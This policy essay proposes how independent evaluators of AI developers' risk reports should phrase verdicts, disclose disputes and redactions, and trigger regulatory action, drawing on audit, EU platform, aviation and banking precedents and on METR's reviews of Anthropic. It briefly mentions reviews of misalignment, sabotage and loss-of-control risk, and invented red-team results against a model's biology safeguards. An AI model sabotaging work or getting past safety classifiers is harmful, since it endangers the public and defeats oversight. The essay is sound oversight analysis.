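- **Agree, but not shown.** The claim is probably right, but the developer's evidence does not establish it. METR reached this verdict in May on Anthropic's February report.
- **Disagree.** The evaluator thinks the risk is higher or lower than the developer claims.
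- **No verdict.** The evaluator did not see enough to judge.

Financial auditors have a similar set of standard statements. In an unqualified opinion, the auditor states that a company's accounts are fair in all material respects under the accounting standards. A qualified opinion makes an exception for a particular matter. In an adverse opinion, the auditor states that the errors are so widespread that the accounts as a whole are unreliable. An auditor who could not get enough evidence to form an opinion issues a disclaimer of opinion.

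| Verdict on a risk claim | Nearest audit opinion | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Unqualified | Accounting standards define "fair", but no standard defines "very low" |
| Agree, but not shown | Unqualified on the accounts, adverse on the company's internal controls | The controls opinion is about the company's processes, not its argument |
| Disagree | Adverse, or qualified if only one matter is in dispute | An adverse opinion covers the accounts as a whole, not one claim |
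| No verdict | Disclaimer | This is the closest match |

The lack of settled standards for describing risk causes the most trouble. If a company counts five years of income from a contract in the first year, its auditor can check whether accounting standards allow it. But if a developer and its evaluator both put the annual chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 2,000, and the developer calls that "very low" while the evaluator calls it "low", they appear to disagree when they differ only over a word. Another developer and evaluator might both write "low" when one means 1 in 10,000 and the other means 1 in 100. An evaluator should therefore give a rough range of probabilities and state whether the dispute is about the number or the label.

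Each claim also needs its own verdict. A single "qualified" opinion on the whole report could hide that the evaluator agreed with the developer about cyberattacks, disagreed about biological weapons and saw too little evidence to judge loss of control.

The audit system also shows the danger of making too much depend on a favourable opinion. The SEC generally does not accept a listed company's annual accounts with a qualified or adverse opinion, so the company has to change the accounts or persuade the auditor. That gives auditors a lot of power, but investors rarely learn what the company and its auditor disagreed about. If a developer could release a model only with its evaluator's agreement, both sides would have a similar reason to settle disagreements in private.

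### One claim, four wordings

Suppose an invented developer, Larkfield, makes this claim about its model Heron: "With safeguards on, there is less than a 1-in-10,000 chance that Heron contributes to a biological catastrophe in the next year." The evaluator could write:

- **Agree:** "We agree. We tested Heron without its safeguards for three weeks and attacked the safeguards ourselves. Our rough estimate is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. We would reconsider if someone found a reliable way past the classifiers."
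- **Agree, but not shown:** "We agree that the chance is below 1 in 10,000, but Larkfield has not shown it. Its trial gave novices two days, which is too short. We relied on our own four-week trial. Larkfield should run a longer one before it uses this argument for a stronger model."
- **Disagree:** "We disagree. Our rough estimate is 1 in 1,000, and we would be surprised if the true figure were below 1 in 5,000. We got past the safeguards in 11 of 40 attempts, while Larkfield assumes that almost nobody can. Larkfield saw these results on March 12 and has kept its estimate."
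- **No verdict:** "We give no verdict. On March 3 we asked for a version of Heron without safeguards, and on March 10 Larkfield declined. We therefore can't tell whether Heron lacks dangerous knowledge or the safeguards are hiding it. Nobody should describe this review as agreement."

Nobody can measure a probability of 1 in 10,000 in a three-week test, so the numbers are judgements, but they show how far apart the two sides are. The stated reason matters more, because another expert can check whether 11 successes in 40 attempts justify a tenfold increase in the estimate.

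The dates in the last example keep readers from mistaking a refusal of access for a gap in the evaluator's work. METR made a similar disclosure in November. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Without METR's disclosure, readers would not know that the question is still open. One option in Anthropic's June proposal would let a government agency treat giving the evaluator too little time or access as a violation in itself, so a developer could not avoid a bad verdict by preventing the evaluator from reaching any.

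### When a listed company loses its auditor

American securities law has a procedure for making disputes between companies and their auditors public when an auditor resigns or is dismissed. The company discloses the dispute under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K, which listed companies use to announce important events.

1. Within four business days, the company files the form. It states who ended the relationship, whether the auditor's opinion in either of the last two years was anything other than clean, and whether the board or its audit committee approved the change.
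2. The company describes any disagreement over accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit in the last two financial years and the months since, if it was serious enough that the auditor would have mentioned it in an opinion had the two sides not resolved it.
3. The company also reports certain warnings from the auditor, for example that it could no longer rely on what managers told it.
4. The company gives the former auditor a copy by the day of filing and asks for a letter to the SEC stating whether the auditor agrees with the company's account and, if not, where it differs. The company must normally file that letter publicly within ten business days.
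5. When the company hires a replacement, it discloses whether it had already consulted the new firm about the disputed matter.

The second step covers disagreements later resolved to the auditor's satisfaction, but not early differences that arose from incomplete facts and disappeared once the auditor had the rest. An AI law could copy that distinction almost word for word, so that evaluators could correct a misunderstanding privately but would have to disclose a serious objection they later dropped.

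The former auditor's letter is also worth copying, because it lets the auditor, and not only the company, describe the split. In October 2024, for example, Ernst & Young resigned as auditor of Super Micro Computer, a server maker. Within four business days, Super Micro disclosed that Ernst & Young was no longer willing to rely on representations from the company's managers and audit committee. The shares fell by about a third that day. Super Micro disagreed with the decision to resign, and in December a special committee of its board reported finding no evidence of misconduct by management. In October, investors could not tell who was right, but they knew there was a serious dispute.

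The procedure has two weaknesses. The company does not have to explain why it dismissed an auditor, and a disagreement with an auditor who stays can remain private indefinitely. An evaluator of AI risk reports should list resolved and unresolved disagreements in every review, and also when it leaves.

### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (Article 37) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to answer their auditors in public. The law firm Cooley compares these audits to the one in Illinois and sees both as part of a wider move toward outside review.

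Every year the platform pays an independent organisation to audit its compliance. The auditor gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" for each obligation, and then gives an overall opinion. If the auditor could not assess something, it must explain why. If an opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable.

The platform then has one month to adopt an audit implementation report explaining how it will carry out the recommendations. It may reject a recommendation, but it must justify the refusal and describe any alternative. It must publish the audit report and the implementation report within three months of receiving the audit, though it may remove confidential information from the public version.

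Platforms published the first reports in late November 2024 and a second set a year later. In the first round, many platforms got a negative overall opinion despite complying with most of their obligations, because under the European Commission's rules one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A platform with a faulty advertising archive could get the same overall opinion as one that had failed at almost everything, so readers learned much more from the separate conclusions.

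Some auditors also gave no conclusion on obligations that the Commission was already investigating. This was understandable, but it left the public without an outside opinion on some of the most serious disputes.

The auditors had few standards for judging whether platforms had taken the "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures that the act requires against risks such as harm to elections. The lack of standards is a more serious problem in AI. Under the Commission's rules, platforms supply the benchmarks they use to measure their own compliance. An auditor who accepts those benchmarks may end up checking whether the platform met its own definition of reasonable. A compliance audit of an AI developer has the same weakness when the developer writes its own safety framework.

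Legislators writing AI laws should copy the duty to answer each recommendation but not the single overall grade. They should also shorten the three-month timetable, because it is half the interval between risk reports in Anthropic's proposal.

### A sequence for publishing a review

The following sequence combines these precedents with what METR and Anthropic have tried. The number of days is a suggestion.

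1. **Day 0: draft.** The evaluator sends the developer its full draft, with a verdict on each claim, and gives a copy to the regulator or another trusted outsider. Nobody can later rewrite the draft without leaving a trace.
2. **Day 10: factual corrections.** The developer sends its corrections in writing, with evidence. The evaluator decides which to accept, and only the evaluator edits the text.
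3. **Day 15: redaction requests.** The developer marks each passage it wants removed and names one of the grounds in the contract. If the two sides can't agree, an arbitrator who may read everything decides within ten days.
4. **Day 30: publication.** The evaluator publishes on this date even if the developer is unhappy. If the arbitrator is late, the evaluator blacks out the disputed passages for the time being and labels them as disputed.
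5. **Day 44: reply.** The developer answers each disagreement and recommendation. It can accept, reject with reasons, or promise more evidence by a date.
6. **Day 75: revision.** The developer publishes any corrected risk report. The evaluator adds a short note on whether its verdict has changed, and the original review stays online.

Step 2 gives the evaluator the final say over edits because readers otherwise don't know what the developer changed. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it drafted a summary for the system card, Anthropic had a chance to edit it, and METR signed off on the final version. METR presumably stood by every sentence, but readers can't tell which ones Anthropic wrote or what it removed.

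The published review should open with a short statement of what the developer could change and what it did change. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give a good example in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covers Anthropic's August report. They disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review and did neither. During Anthropic's check, they made small wording changes but changed no conclusions. They also called the review "relatively lightweight" and said it was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which should keep readers from mistaking it for a full investigation.

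METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states even more briefly that no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions, except where METR noted otherwise. If an evaluator can't say this, readers know to be more careful.

METR (2026) also tried something like the last step in March, when it reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report, dated February 11 and March 3, and published both reviews with an appendix on how they differed. This takes little extra work and shows what the developer improved after criticism.

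### METR's November assessment: a dispute behind redactions

A good sequence is of little use if the developer removes the evidence. The clearest case so far is METR's assessment, published on November 5, of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times the old rate. METR attributed most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, to Anthropic's use of AI, though it thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but had changed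 its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it learned more.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval leaves out some important uncertainty. According to Bot Mutiny, other methods of analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggested that this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are.

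Anthropic's policy has a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

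This redaction changed the apparent pace only slightly, but it was material because it would have led readers of the public report to think that Anthropic was below its threshold, when the private report showed that the company could not be sure.

Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's full report of about 100 pages. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

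Secrecy on this scale weakens a dispute because outside experts cannot examine the evidence. Much of it had more than one plausible interpretation, and METR's own team was not unanimous. An outside expert might have read it differently or found a mistake. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

The redactions also left critics with weaker evidence to attack. The public version includes informal Slack polls in which Anthropic staff guessed how much more productive AI made them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the average for the most capable internal model was about 12 times, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Sceptics can easily dismiss them, but they can't see the company's measurements of algorithmic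 efficiency, which might persuade them or prove them wrong.

Because readers have to trust METR, they also need to know more about its staff. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Such conflicts would matter much less if the evidence were public.

Secrecy also makes it easier for a developer to reply vaguely. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He did not have to answer the strongest evidence, because nobody outside could cite it. He promised that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis, including where it stands relative to its policy, according to ETV Bharat. A useful reply would give a number for the speedup and explain any difference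 from METR's.

The assessment was still worth publishing because, without it, the public would not know that Anthropic's August wording was more reassuring than its private estimate. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the project as her colleagues' work, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold, based on her reading of their report and Anthropic's policy. Her statement is compatible with METR's formal review because she was discussing the autumn, whereas the review covered the models of July 15.

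A regulator or another evaluator could restore some of the lost confidence by reading all 100 pages and publishing a paragraph on whether the hidden evidence supports METR's verdict. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. Redactions could also expire, since a training method that would help a competitor today may be common knowledge in a year. Other experts could then check whether METR had read the evidence correctly. This would come too late to settle the original dispute, but it would help people decide how much to trust METR next time.

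### What goes wrong, and what might fix it

#### Standard wording

Evaluators who worry about criticism tend to use phrases that nobody can fault, such as "nothing came to our attention that would contradict the developer's assessment". An evaluator who barely looked could truthfully write the same sentence. For decades, American audit reports were nearly identical apart from the company's name. In 2017 the PCAOB adopted a rule requiring auditors to describe the matters in each audit that needed especially difficult judgement, and it took effect for the largest companies in 2019. Britain had introduced a similar rule a few years earlier, but Elizabeth Gutierrez and colleagues (2018) found no clear sign that investors reacted more to the longer reports.

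A law that only requires more explanation may produce longer standard wording. It would be better to require evaluators to give a probability range, the piece of evidence that mattered most, and a finding that would change their mind, because these are hard to write in general terms. An inspector could compare an evaluator's last few reviews and ask about any paragraph that appears in all of them.

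#### Disputes settled before publication

Exchanging drafts improves reports, but it can also hide the mistakes in earlier drafts. Suppose an evaluator disagrees with five claims in a draft, and the developer fixes four of them before publication. The public sees one disagreement and concludes that the developer assesses its risks well, even though the evaluator had to point out four important mistakes.

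The remedy is a list of resolved disagreements, modeled on the rule for departing auditors. Each entry needs only a sentence or two on what the developer first claimed, what the evaluator objected to and what changed. Developers might respond by showing evaluators weaker drafts less often. That would be a drawback, but not a large one if the law sets a deadline for giving the evaluator the report.

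#### Lawsuits and lost access

METR noted in its November assessment that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It criticised them anyway, but a smaller evaluator with one or two clients might not. The best protection is a fixed term that the developer can't end early, and a public notice and a letter from the evaluator if the relationship ends.

Evaluators also risk being sued. The FRONTIER Act would limit suits by victims of a catastrophe, which would mostly protect evaluators that were too lenient. An evaluator that is too harsh is more likely to be sued by the developer, for defamation or breach of confidence. A law could protect opinions that an evaluator gives honestly as part of a required review, unless the evaluator knew a statement was false or disclosed something an arbitrator had told it to remove.

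Developers also have legal worries. Cooley warns that audit findings may become evidence in lawsuits and advises companies to consider how legal privilege applies to the audit process. A company following that advice may argue over every critical sentence or prefer to raise its objections by phone. Requiring written comments makes both harder to hide but can't prevent them.

#### Mistaken evaluators

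An independent and careful evaluator can still be wrong. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If METR had published a verdict based on its earlier expectations, it would have told the public that Anthropic was well below its threshold. METR's November estimate could also be wrong, and METR listed reasons it might be too high or too low. For example, Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later increase look larger than it is.

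The evaluator should link to the developer's reply from the top of the review, so that the developer has a fair chance to point out such errors. If the two sides still differ greatly on an important risk, the regulator could ask a second evaluator to judge only the disputed claim and to write its verdict before seeing the first evaluator's.

Evaluators should also make some predictions that readers can check later, such as the next model's benchmark score or how many hours a hired team will need to get past its safeguards. It is hard to check whether 1 in 1,000 was the right estimate for a catastrophe that did not happen. After ten checkable predictions, readers would have some evidence of whether an evaluator tends to be too alarmed or too relaxed, and could take that into account the next time it disagrees with a developer.

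## What a regulator does after a public disagreement

Larkfield, the invented developer from the last section, says the annual risk of its model Heron contributing to a biological catastrophe is very low, below 1 in 10,000. Its evaluator got past Heron's safeguards in 11 of 40 attempts, puts the risk at about 1 in 1,000, and has published a review calling that risk significant. Suppose Heron is already on sale and earns $1 billion a month. The law could require no further action, or it could let a regulator take Heron off the market.

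### From publicity to a ban

Publicity is the mildest effect, and it works best when the people who read about the disagreement are also the people at risk. Super Micro's investors sold their shares because false accounts would have cost them money. A biological catastrophe would mostly harm people who have never used Heron, so Larkfield's customers have little reason to leave.

A duty to answer, like the one EU platforms have, would require Larkfield to respond to the 11 successful attacks. It might reply that the evaluator's staff are far more skilled than any likely attacker. That claim is easy to make, but it would be specific and on the record, and Larkfield could face a penalty if its own files contradicted it.

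The regulator could also order a second evaluation of the disputed claim. Suppose the second team gets past the safeguards in only 3 of 40 attempts. The regulator should not average the two results, because an attacker needs only one method that works. The second team should therefore repeat the first team's attacks as well as trying its own. If the first team's attacks still succeed, the second team's lower score reflects its skill more than Heron's safety.

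In an agency inquiry, officials can demand internal records and question staff under oath, so they may find evidence that Larkfield did not share with the evaluator. The inquiry can take months, and Heron stays on sale in the meantime.

A fine changes a company's behavior only if it exceeds what the company gains by continuing the violation. The maximum fine in Illinois for a first violation is $1 million, which equals about 45 minutes of Heron's revenue. If Larkfield earned $20 billion a year in total, a 2% fine would be $400 million, or 12 days of Heron's revenue, and Larkfield might pay it without changing anything.

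Limits on deployment are the strongest effect of a disagreement, but they can be partial. Officials could make Larkfield restrict Heron's advanced biology help to vetted laboratories, hold back its next model, or withdraw Heron. The narrower limits are easier to justify on uncertain evidence and do less damage if the evaluator is wrong. Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act could go as far as suspending a model.

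### The options in Anthropic's framework

In its June proposals, Anthropic firmly recommends penalties for developers that fail to conduct required evaluations, publish a safety framework or report incidents. The penalties would rise with repeated violations and with the company's global revenue. Anthropic is less sure how a government should block a dangerous model, and offers options that legislators could combine. Under these, an agency would read the system cards, risk reports and independent reviews, and look for any of four violations:

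| Violation | Larkfield's position |
|---|---|
| The developer has not completed and published the required documents or evaluation | No violation, because everything is public |
| The evaluator was not sufficiently disinterested or qualified | Larkfield can hardly argue this, because it would be admitting a violation |
| The evaluator had too little time or access | A violation only if Larkfield had, for example, refused to provide Heron without its safeguards |
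| The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe from the models as deployed, even with safeguards | A violation, because of the evaluator's finding |

The agency could then seek a fine, a ban on deploying further covered models until Larkfield corrects the violation or, in extreme cases, restrictions on Heron. The ban is probably the most useful because it gives Larkfield a strong reason to fix its safeguards without cutting off people who already rely on Heron.

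Anthropic also suggests limits on the agency's power. The agency might have to ask a court for any remedy instead of imposing it directly. If the court took nine months and the evaluator's estimate was right, the chance of a catastrophe during the wait would be about 1 in 1,300. For imminent risks, Anthropic would allow faster lawsuits, or provisional remedies that lapse after a set period unless a court upholds them. But a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year may not count as imminent, so Larkfield's case could well go through the slower process. Developers could also challenge a remedy through expedited judicial review.

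It is unclear what the court would have to decide. On a literal reading, the fourth violation occurs when an evaluator *finds* a significant risk, whether or not the finding is correct. Checking only that the review contains the finding would give Larkfield little protection, but to check whether the finding is true, a judge would have to decide a dispute between biologists. A drafter could instead ask the court to decide whether the finding was reasonable on the evidence, which is closer to what judges normally do when they review an agency's decision.

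Another limit would let the agency act only on the four violations, never on its own assessment of risk. This limit is reasonable because officials could otherwise punish a company they disliked by declaring its models dangerous. Anthropic had recently been in such a conflict with the government. Quartz reported that the government had put the company on a national security blacklist after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic was fighting the blacklisting in court when it published the framework, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

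But this limit makes the agency's power to act depend on the evaluator's wording. If the evaluator had called Heron's risk "moderate", the agency could not have acted, even if its own biologists thought the risk was severe. Anthropic does not define "significant", so an evaluator who wanted to avoid a dispute could choose a milder word for the same 1 in 1,000 risk. A developer's own risk report can also trigger the violation, which gives developers a reason never to call a risk "significant". The law should set the trigger as a range of probabilities and let the agency order a second evaluation when its own staff disagree with the first.

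The words "as deployed" create another gap. If an evaluator concluded that a finished but unused model was dangerous, the fourth violation would not seem to apply until Larkfield deployed it. The agency could stop the model only if Larkfield had already committed a violation. Lawmakers who want to prevent a dangerous release should also cover models that a developer is preparing to deploy.

### Section 10A: a private warning to the regulator

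Evaluators should report some findings to the regulator before publishing the details. Suppose an evaluator learns that Larkfield told the regulator that its biological classifiers covered all of Heron's traffic, when Larkfield's executives knew the classifiers didn't. Publishing the location of the gap before Larkfield closes it would help attackers.

American financial auditors have a procedure for reporting illegal acts privately. Congress added Section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act in 1995, and it works as follows:

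1. An auditor who learns that a company has or may have broken the law tells management and makes sure the board or its audit committee knows.
2. The auditor reports formally to the board if the likely illegal act has a material effect on the accounts, senior managers have not dealt with it properly, and the auditor expects this to lead to its resignation or a nonstandard audit report.
3. The board has one business day to inform the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
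4. If the copy does not arrive, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC, even if it has resigned.

These reports are not public. The law also protects auditors from private lawsuits over what they say in them, a protection worth extending to AI evaluators.

Auditors' concerns rarely led to a formal report in the law's early years. GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), a review by Congress's audit office, counted 29 reports from the start of 1996 to May 15, 2003, or about four a year. The SEC had taken action against eight of the companies named, was still investigating 10, and had closed 11 cases without formal action. It had also taken action against auditors in seven cases for allegedly failing to report. Five of the auditors accepted suspensions of one to 10 years.

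For comparison, the same office's 2002 study counted 919 corrections to accounts due to accounting irregularities between January 1997 and June 2002. Many would not have met Section 10A's conditions, but the difference is still large.

The accountants' professional body said that reports were rare because managers or directors usually dealt with a problem once the auditor raised it. According to GAO's earlier *Review of Reporting Under Section 10A*, SEC officials accepted this as one reason but thought auditors might also be deciding that no report was required. The count of 29 fits either explanation, so it doesn't show whether the rule often worked without a report being filed or failed when it was most needed because auditors found reasons not to report.

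An AI version of the rule would need to cover more than illegal acts. Larkfield broke the law if it lied about its classifiers, but it may honestly believe that Heron's risk is very low. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour referral for imminent catastrophic risk covers some of the cases that a rule about illegal acts would miss. The agency should publish how many private reports it receives each year and what it did about them. The evaluator should still publish its verdict on time, leaving out only the details that would help an attacker. Otherwise, a developer could use private reporting to keep a disagreement quiet.

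### The Boeing 737 MAX

Dario Amodei has compared AI to cars, aircraft and medicines, which all have binding safety rules. Aviation shows that such rules can fail when a regulator relies on reviewers it does not supervise well enough.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets approved employees of a manufacturer certify much of an aircraft's design on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 people in this program when it developed the 737 MAX, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw them. These employees were supposed to represent the FAA, but Boeing paid and managed them.

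Boeing gave the 737 MAX a program called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. It was first designed to move the horizontal tail up to 0.6 degrees per activation, but Boeing raised that limit to 2.5 degrees during development. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

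In its September 2020 final report, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed the 737 MAX crashes on Boeing's faulty technical assumptions and lack of openness, and on "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee found that some of Boeing's authorized reviewers had failed to pass on important information, and it described cases in which FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own engineers. The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in February 2021 that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

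The FAA was also slow to use its power. In December 2018 its staff estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had already told airlines to remind pilots how to respond to the fault, and it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded them three days after the second crash, after most other countries had done so.

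Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegation but changed how it works:

- The FAA must approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and give them advisers at the agency.
- Managers may not interfere with these employees' work for the FAA.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can act without the pilot's command.
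- The FAA may not delegate certain findings about critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond.

In February 2024, an expert panel created by the act reported that Boeing's new management structure had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against its reviewers. Some opportunities remained because managers could still affect the reviewers' pay and their chances of being laid off.

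Independent AI evaluators would not be the developer's employees, so they should be freer than Boeing's reviewers were. The closer parallel is between the FAA and an AI agency that may act only on other people's findings. Such an agency could easily stop employing anyone able to question those findings. The rule about critical features is a good model. If a developer's case rests on a new kind of safeguard, the agency's own specialists should check the main assumptions before leaving the rest to an evaluator.

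### When a verdict can stop a product

A developer can ignore a verdict that has no consequences. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) raises this objection to a federal plan that might let officials review new models but not block them.

But a verdict that can stop a product puts far more pressure on the evaluator. Three months off the market would cost Larkfield $3 billion in revenue, more than a thousand times its likely yearly share of the cost of evaluators. A company in that position would have good reason to spend heavily on lawyers, rival experts and complaints about the evaluator.

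Boeing's reviewers felt this kind of pressure. In an internal survey in November 2016, during certification of the MAX, 39% of respondents reported potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The Gujarat pollution auditors, whose readings could lead to penalties, reported far too many plants as just below the legal limit. If the word "significant" can block a model, AI evaluators may similarly write many reviews that stop just short of using it.

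Verdicts should still have consequences. A law could make the milder ones automatic and leave the severe ones to officials. If an evaluator disagreed with Larkfield about a major risk, Larkfield would have to respond and the agency would have to commission a second evaluation. The agency would then decide whether to seek limits on deployment, using both reviews, Larkfield's response and advice from its own staff. Larkfield would have less to gain from pressuring one evaluator, because that evaluator's verdict would no longer decide the outcome.

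This would give officials more discretion than Anthropic's options do, and it would move some of the pressure onto them. Officials can be timid or partisan, but they would have to publish reasons that a court could review, and Larkfield could not choose or dismiss them. The process would take time, so the agency would need the power to restrict the disputed use, such as Heron's advanced biology help, until the second team finished.

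### Should the government do the review itself?

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants the government to review the most powerful models before release. He says outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace official review, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 provides only for voluntary access. Gottheimer's office responded to the order in a statement, accepting that responsible companies would cooperate but arguing that the country could not count on every company to do so.

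The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and the New York Republican Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before releasing them or deploying substantially modified versions. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for dangerous capabilities related to cyberattacks and chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

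His point about clearances is strong. The danger from Heron depends partly on which groups want a biological weapon and what they already know, and intelligence agencies may have secret information about both. A government reviewer also has no client to lose and doesn't need to negotiate a contract to see the logs.

In banking, for example, American supervisors have for many years kept teams of resident examiners in the largest banks. The examiners have a legal right to see internal records and can demand changes without first going to court. After the lead examiner at Riggs Bank took a job there, Congress acted in 2004 to protect examiners' independence by requiring senior examiners to wait a year after leaving government before joining a bank they had overseen.

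Even so, bank supervisors sometimes fail to act on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that its supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. Depositors didn't know about these findings because bank examinations are confidential. A published review might have pressured the bank and its supervisors, though with a bank it might also have started the run on deposits.

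An AI developer is less likely than a bank to suffer a run, so the case for publishing a regulator's reasoning is stronger. But an intelligence agency would probably classify much of its reasoning, so if the NSA cleared the model Heron, the public might learn only that it had gone on sale.

A government may also lack the expertise. Hatheway points out that private companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and hire nearly 70% of new AI PhDs. She also doubts that federal testing is independent of the industry, because the Commerce Department's testing center relies on voluntary agreements and describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. She would prefer a network of well-funded institutes at universities and nonprofits. The work of Britain's AI Security Institute suggests that governments can recruit good testers if they pay for them, but recruiting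 takes time.

The deadline in Gottheimer's bill makes staffing especially important. Suppose six developers each submitted four models or major updates a year. The NSA would have 24 reviews to do, with an average of about two running at a time if each took 30 days and four if each took 60. If the NSA missed the deadline, a model could go on sale without a completed review. The deadline protects companies from endless delay, but a future administration could weaken the system by leaving posts empty. It would be safer to let the developer ask a court for permission when the government is late.

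The NSA review is also narrower than a risk report. As MeriTalk describes it, the review would not cover loss of control or the automation of research, which was the subject of METR's November dispute with Anthropic. Because the review takes place before deployment, it might also miss the risks of models that a company trains but never releases.

Governments have their own interests in AI. Officials might be too harsh on a company they have blacklisted, as they did with Anthropic, or too lenient on one whose models the military wants quickly.

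OpenAI has moved toward supporting mandatory checks. In June 2026, Sam Altman urged Congress to reject pre-release approvals and instead fund testing by the Commerce Department (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*). By September, the company wanted mandatory rules that included independent assessment and evaluation "gates" before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). How much these gates would restrict OpenAI depends on who decides whether a model passes.

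The next Congress may have to decide that. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won both chambers in November, and Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, possibly without her Republican co-author. The new version would override only weaker state laws and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Congress could adopt both this approach and Gottheimer's. Anthropic suggests that government evaluation could supplement independent evaluators and perhaps eventually replace them. For now, supplementing them looks wiser. Officials with security clearances could test for weapons risks while outside evaluators review the whole report and publish their findings.
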